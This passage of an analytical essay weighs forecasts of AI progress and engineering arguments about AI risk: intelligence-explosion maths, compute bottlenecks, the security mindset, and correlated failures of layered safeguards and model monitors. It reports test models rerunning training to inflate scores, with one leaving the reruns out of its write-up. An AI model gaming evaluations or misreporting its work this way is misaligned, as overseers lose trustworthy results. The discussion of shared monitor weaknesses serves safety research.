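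Public figures have made much larger errors in this direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among the five predictions settled by September, including Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its results don't show how often any person or group is wrong. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

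Almost everyone underestimated AI's benchmark scores and revenue, but not its effects on public opinion or the economy. The AI Digest's respondents thought 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

A scenario's grade can also change quickly. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*) were using a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that is right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and three times the historical rate, so this estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score.

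### Which trend line?

Trend lines did well in FRI's tournament but have failed badly elsewhere. OpenAI's trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months stopped holding almost as soon as the company published it. The chip industry's roadmap projected that clock speeds would keep rising, but the rise soon ended.

Other trends gave forecasts that were too low. Many of the AI Digest's forecasters multiplied AI revenue by two or three to allow for a year's growth, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

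A trend line's forecast can depend heavily on the period used to fit it, as METR's time horizons show. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, FRI asked its panel for the longest task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. The horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and continuing at that rate until December gives 3.4 hours. But it had been doubling faster since 2024. Earlier in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Doubling every four months gives a horizon of 6.4 hours by December.

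METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd had predicted six hours and seemed on course in October. He says his earlier forecasts were too slow because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between it and the slower one.

Forecasting with a trend line therefore still requires judgment. The forecaster has to choose what to measure and how far back to look, and notice when the cause of the trend is about to run out. Engineers might be good at that last part, since Lohn and Musser only had to add up the costs to see that compute could not keep growing at its old rate.

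### Nobody has tested the engineers

None of these surveys and tournaments gives separate results for engineers in hardware, networking, computer systems or security. FRI divides its experts into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry group work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Some of them may well design chips or run clusters, but FRI doesn't report their answers separately.

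The differences between the groups that FRI does report are small. In its summary of the panel's first three surveys, FRI compared every pair of groups on every question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. People's disciplines therefore explained little of their disagreement, even though economists have a reputation for scepticism and AI company staff for optimism. It would be a little surprising if hardware engineers were very different, but the survey results don't rule it out. Two groups can also give the same average forecast for different reasons, and one may know much more about a particular question.

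Small differences in accuracy would be hard to detect. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, or 18 per cent of the typical spread between individuals. By the usual formula, a study needs about 480 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, and the whole tournament had 169 people.

This leaves open whether the engineers in earlier sections made worse forecasts than AI researchers would have. They may have been wrong simply because nearly everyone was, and the researchers' forecast of 2054 for a major mathematical breakthrough fits that explanation. But the two groups answered different questions. Engineers mostly predicted that some resource would run out, while the surveyed researchers estimated when AI would reach some ability. The surveys also include people who would never have published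 a forecast.

A fair test would put the same questions to engineers and AI researchers, including some about the engineers' own subjects. FRI has already asked its panel one suitable question, which is what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030. The median expert expects 7 per cent and the median superforecaster 6 per cent. If FRI also asked a few hundred power and data-centre engineers, their answers could show whether knowing the hardware helps to predict how much of it people will run.

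## Which engineering intuitions carry over to AI risk?

Engineers also draw on their experience when they argue about how dangerous AI could become. Some say physical limits would stop AI from improving itself out of control. Others say alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, needs the habits of computer security. Still others say several imperfect safeguards will be good enough together. These arguments mostly concern systems that nobody has built, so we can't score them like the forecasts in earlier sections. But researchers have begun to test some of the assumptions behind them.

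### Exponential costs

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one and start an "intelligence explosion". Current versions of the idea usually concern software. AI systems would do AI research and make the algorithms more efficient, so the same chips could run more or better AI researchers.

Dettmers calls this a fantasy, in the same essay where he says chips have stopped improving. He argues that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each gain of the same size takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. Physical resources compete for space and time, and most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones, so they add less. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled theories out. A superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything,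 would face the same rising need for resources. He expects it to fill gaps in what people can do without extending the frontier.

Rising costs don't settle the matter, because the resources of a self-improving system would rise too. Suppose that software efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research effort so far doubles. To double efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes

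2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last and progress slows down. If r is 1.5, each takes 21 per cent less time and progress speeds up. Effort has to grow exponentially in both cases, so Dettmers's premise can't tell us which one we are in.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These estimates come from limited data. r must also fall eventually, because every algorithm needs some operations to run. The calculation also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

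### Is the brain near its limits?

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on neuroscience, deep learning and GPU programming, makes a different physical argument in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain wasted nearly all of its energy, engineers who matched its efficiency could still improve hardware a millionfold, and an AI might make those gains quickly. But if the brain is already near the physical limit, matching its efficiency will use up most of the possible gains.

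Cannell thinks the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the energy efficiency limit for its size. He assumes a synapse, a connection between neurons, does something like an eight-bit multiplication. In a noisy analogue device, that takes about 100,000 charge carriers, each with around 0.1 electronvolts of energy. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the minimum power is about 0.2 watts, and he adds as much as another watt for signals travelling along the brain's wiring. The brain uses about 10 watts.

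Eliezer Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Some physicists also think it is far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires for such a simple message. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, makes a similar point about single neurons in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a direct reply to Cannell.

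Part of this dispute is about which limit to use. Riedel and Wolpert compare the brain's energy use with the least energy that its information could require. Cannell compares the brain with the best reliable device of the same size and general type, which is a much easier standard to meet.

Even if Cannell is right, his limit may not matter much. An AI that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would need 10 kilowatts, which costs about $1.20 an hour at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. People's brains also use similar amounts of power, yet some people discover far more than others. So we can't infer from a limit on energy per operation how much a mind can achieve with those operations.

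*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a human-level AI would need. It gives a 75 per cent chance that a single 2023 gaming PC could run such an AI at human speed, after a few years of work on the algorithms. Its biggest disagreement with Cannell, still unresolved, is over memory. The essay estimates that a brain holds at most about 12 gigabytes of learned information, while Cannell puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, roughly 800 times more.

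Cannell's argument about time is better. An AI that designs an improved version of itself still has to train it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, written when GPT-4 was one of the largest models, he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10²⁶ operations a day. If training a human-level AI took 10²⁶ operations and the next level took ten times as many, training the next level would occupy all of those chips for about ten days. He concluded that an intelligence explosion within days or hours was possible but unlikely.

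This limit was close enough to matter, but it has since moved. The Colossus 2 data centre alone has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, more than Cannell's estimate for the whole world. It could do 10²⁷ operations in about eight days at full speed, or in just under three weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. An overnight explosion is still hard to believe, but this doesn't rule out one that takes months. Davidson and Houlden consider this slower kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and give about a 60 per cent chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth.

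### Researchers without enough chips

If AI systems did the work of millions of researchers but had no more chips for experiments, most of them might be left waiting.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage limits how fast progress can go, however many researchers there are. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

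*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper over that period while wages rose. The companies shifted so strongly towards computation that the estimate was 2.58, which means chips and researchers replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models. The largest models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though each operation got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

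The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption in effect fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which the second estimate depends on. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute.

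Davidson had already answered an earlier version of the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had used an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. Davidson showed how an elasticity σ limits the speed of progress with unlimited AI researchers and no extra chips. If the two inputs start out equally important, progress can be at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times as fast as it is now.

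| Source of the estimate | σ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, counting large experiments | about 0 | 1× |
| US manufacturing | 0.71 | 6× |
| Low end of Davidson's likely range | 0.83 | 32× |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting compute at adjusted prices | 0.89 | about 300× |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting compute | 2.58 | no ceiling |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because a huge number of excellent researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. A washing-machine factory can't make similar savings. Also, economists have mostly studied changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to equipment, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

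Davidson also anticipated the argument that near-frontier experiments are essential to algorithmic progress. Training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good reply to the claim that σ is zero, though a milder bottleneck could have gone unnoticed while companies were also hiring many more researchers. He gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

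Chips could run short in other ways too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the compute needed to train new models and to run the AI researchers. Some theoretical work leaves these limits out. For example, the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only whether AI can replace human thinking in research.

### Getting more from each experiment

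In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each of eight tasks as the standard.

The experts needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to get equally good results (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The compute efficiency of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An AI that needs half as many GPU-hours per discovery eases a chip shortage in the same way faster chips would.

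But the models' final results, regardless of the computation used, had doubled steadily every 14.6 months. Models' efficiency at reaching a given standard was improving much faster than the standard they could reach. The tasks also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

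They also tested whether thinking can replace experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 became about 1.4 times as efficient when they made it think at length between experiments, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may not be real. In another test, models predicted the results of experiments before seeing them, which matters because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use chips to run the experiment. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

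All of this took place on single chips, so it doesn't show whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the forecast chance of runaway progress from better research judgment alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the trend would hold for research on far larger clusters.

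*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown in training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human method's paper in training did not fully match the method either.

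This is a single invention, so it is weak evidence about others. But the models had 75 times as much GPU time as in TasteVal and still failed, which suggests that a shortage of chips was not the limiting factor. They seem to have lacked good ideas and careful execution. In TasteVal, too, none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so those tasks may not have required one.

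If AI systems get better at having ideas, chips could become the constraint, which they are not today. An engineer's instinct to ask what will run out next is useful here, but we can't determine the value of σ from it.

### Does training create an adversary?

Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how someone could make any given system fail. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that alignment needs this habit, and that the habit involves more than blocking every attack the designer can think of. For example, a merely cautious engineer adds more protection around the file that holds users' passwords. Storing only a scrambled version of each password is safer because it relies on fewer assumptions, and a thief who steals the file gains little.

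Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful search for high-scoring actions will find the flaws in the goal its designers gave it, much as an attacker would, even if the AI doesn't hate anyone. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a mistake in the scoring and gets the top score. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never choose such a plan, but one that picks the best of ten million random plans almost certainly will. Ordinary testing samples typical behaviour, so it can easily miss a flaw that the search will find. And if the AI is powerful enough, its first serious failure may leave nobody able to correct it.

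Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disagrees in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that security engineers defend a finished system against an existing opponent, whereas developers who train a model choose its data and adjust its parameters directly. A hostile AI would appear only if that training had already gone wrong. Pope also thinks machine learning is too unlike computer security for intuitions to transfer. For example, engineers can often average the parameters of two models that started from the same one and get a third working model, which would be absurd with two ordinary programs.

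Pope is right that a security engineer's experience doesn't show that training will produce an opponent, but Yudkowsky's argument about search doesn't depend on there being one. Training that rewards high scores can reinforce cheating even if the model has no wider aims, and developers have seen this many times. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether such failures stay local and fixable or lead to models that generally work against their developers.

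Some evidence would favour Yudkowsky:

- Cheating gets more common or better hidden as models become more capable.
- Models behave well mainly when they can tell that someone is testing them.
- Training that removes one exploit leads to a subtler one.

Pope's view would be better supported if ordinary training made cheating steadily rarer, if good behaviour carried over to situations developers had not trained for, and if skilled outsiders tried hard to find hidden aims and failed.

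So far the evidence is mixed. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance. Owen and Bye report that the models' reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. This looks like search exploiting a weak measure of success, but Owen and Bye can't tell how much was intentional. Jaffe and Sherburn, by contrast, found no cheating in the leading models' official submissions, partly because they had designed the prompts and tasks to prevent it.

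Developers can borrow methods from security without settling this dispute, because independent testing and designs that rely on few assumptions are useful whichever side is right. But to judge whether a particular model is trying to deceive them, developers need evidence about that model, which experience with firewalls can't provide.

### When safeguards fail together

Companies often protect AI systems with several checks. A model might refuse a harmful request, a filter might block the answer, and a monitor might alert a person. If each check misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases and the misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 per cent (0.1³). But if they all miss the same cases, together they still miss 10 per cent.

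Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Reactor engineers have long estimated what share of failures have a common cause, which they call common-mode failures. With checks that each miss 10 per cent, the calculation gives:

| Share of each check's misses that come from a common cause | Missed by three checks | Missed by six checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
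| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even a small shared weakness soon dominates, and after that more checks of the same kind barely help.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. The programs were good, failing about 700 times each on average, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so different students made mistakes on the same ones.

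Backup programs were still worth having. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three of the programs would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program, averaged over all possible groups of three. An engineer who assumed independent failures and multiplied the failure rates would have expected about a 640-fold improvement, overestimating the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

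Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers would have led them to agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering exam questions is different from detecting attacks, but the result is a reason to be cautious about having one model check another. As models improve, each makes fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

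Safeguards could also become linked after people start using them. Suppose several AI agents check each other's work, and one starts to let cheating through. If the others copied it, a company that had tested each agent separately would have overestimated the group's safety.

A set of checks can easily share a weakness. In TasteVal, the auditor that looked for cheating ran on Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models under test. People then confirmed only what the auditor had flagged, so they would not have caught any cheating it missed. The leading models' official submissions may well have been clean, as the auditor found.

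A better way to measure layered safeguards is to run them all against the same attacks and count the attacks that get past all of them. Designers can also choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. An argument might fool both a model and the model that monitors it, but it can't affect ordinary code that denies the model access to a bank account. That code may have bugs, but it is unlikely to share the models' weakness.

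### Bad forecasts and good warnings

People who badly misjudge how capable AI will become can still be right about how it will fail. Some people thought compounding errors would keep AI agents from working. They underestimated how far agents would improve, but their arithmetic still applies where an agent cannot undo its mistakes. Security experts correctly predicted that prompt injection would persist, although many did not foresee how quickly AI would get good at hacking.

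Engineers are more likely to be right when they say a safeguard can fail than when they say AI cannot do something. A safeguard can fail if just one weakness remains, and people or machines tend to find it. A claim that AI cannot do something is wrong as soon as anyone finds one way to do it, and thousands of well-paid people are looking.

Some warnings depend on a forecast. Cannell says that he expected brain-inspired neural networks to lead to human-level AI and that Yudkowsky did not. If so, we should trust Yudkowsky less on what training will produce inside such a network. Yudkowsky's argument about searching millions of plans is unaffected, because it holds for any system that searches well enough. Knight and Leveson's result doesn't depend on a forecast either, since their programs failed together without being intelligent.
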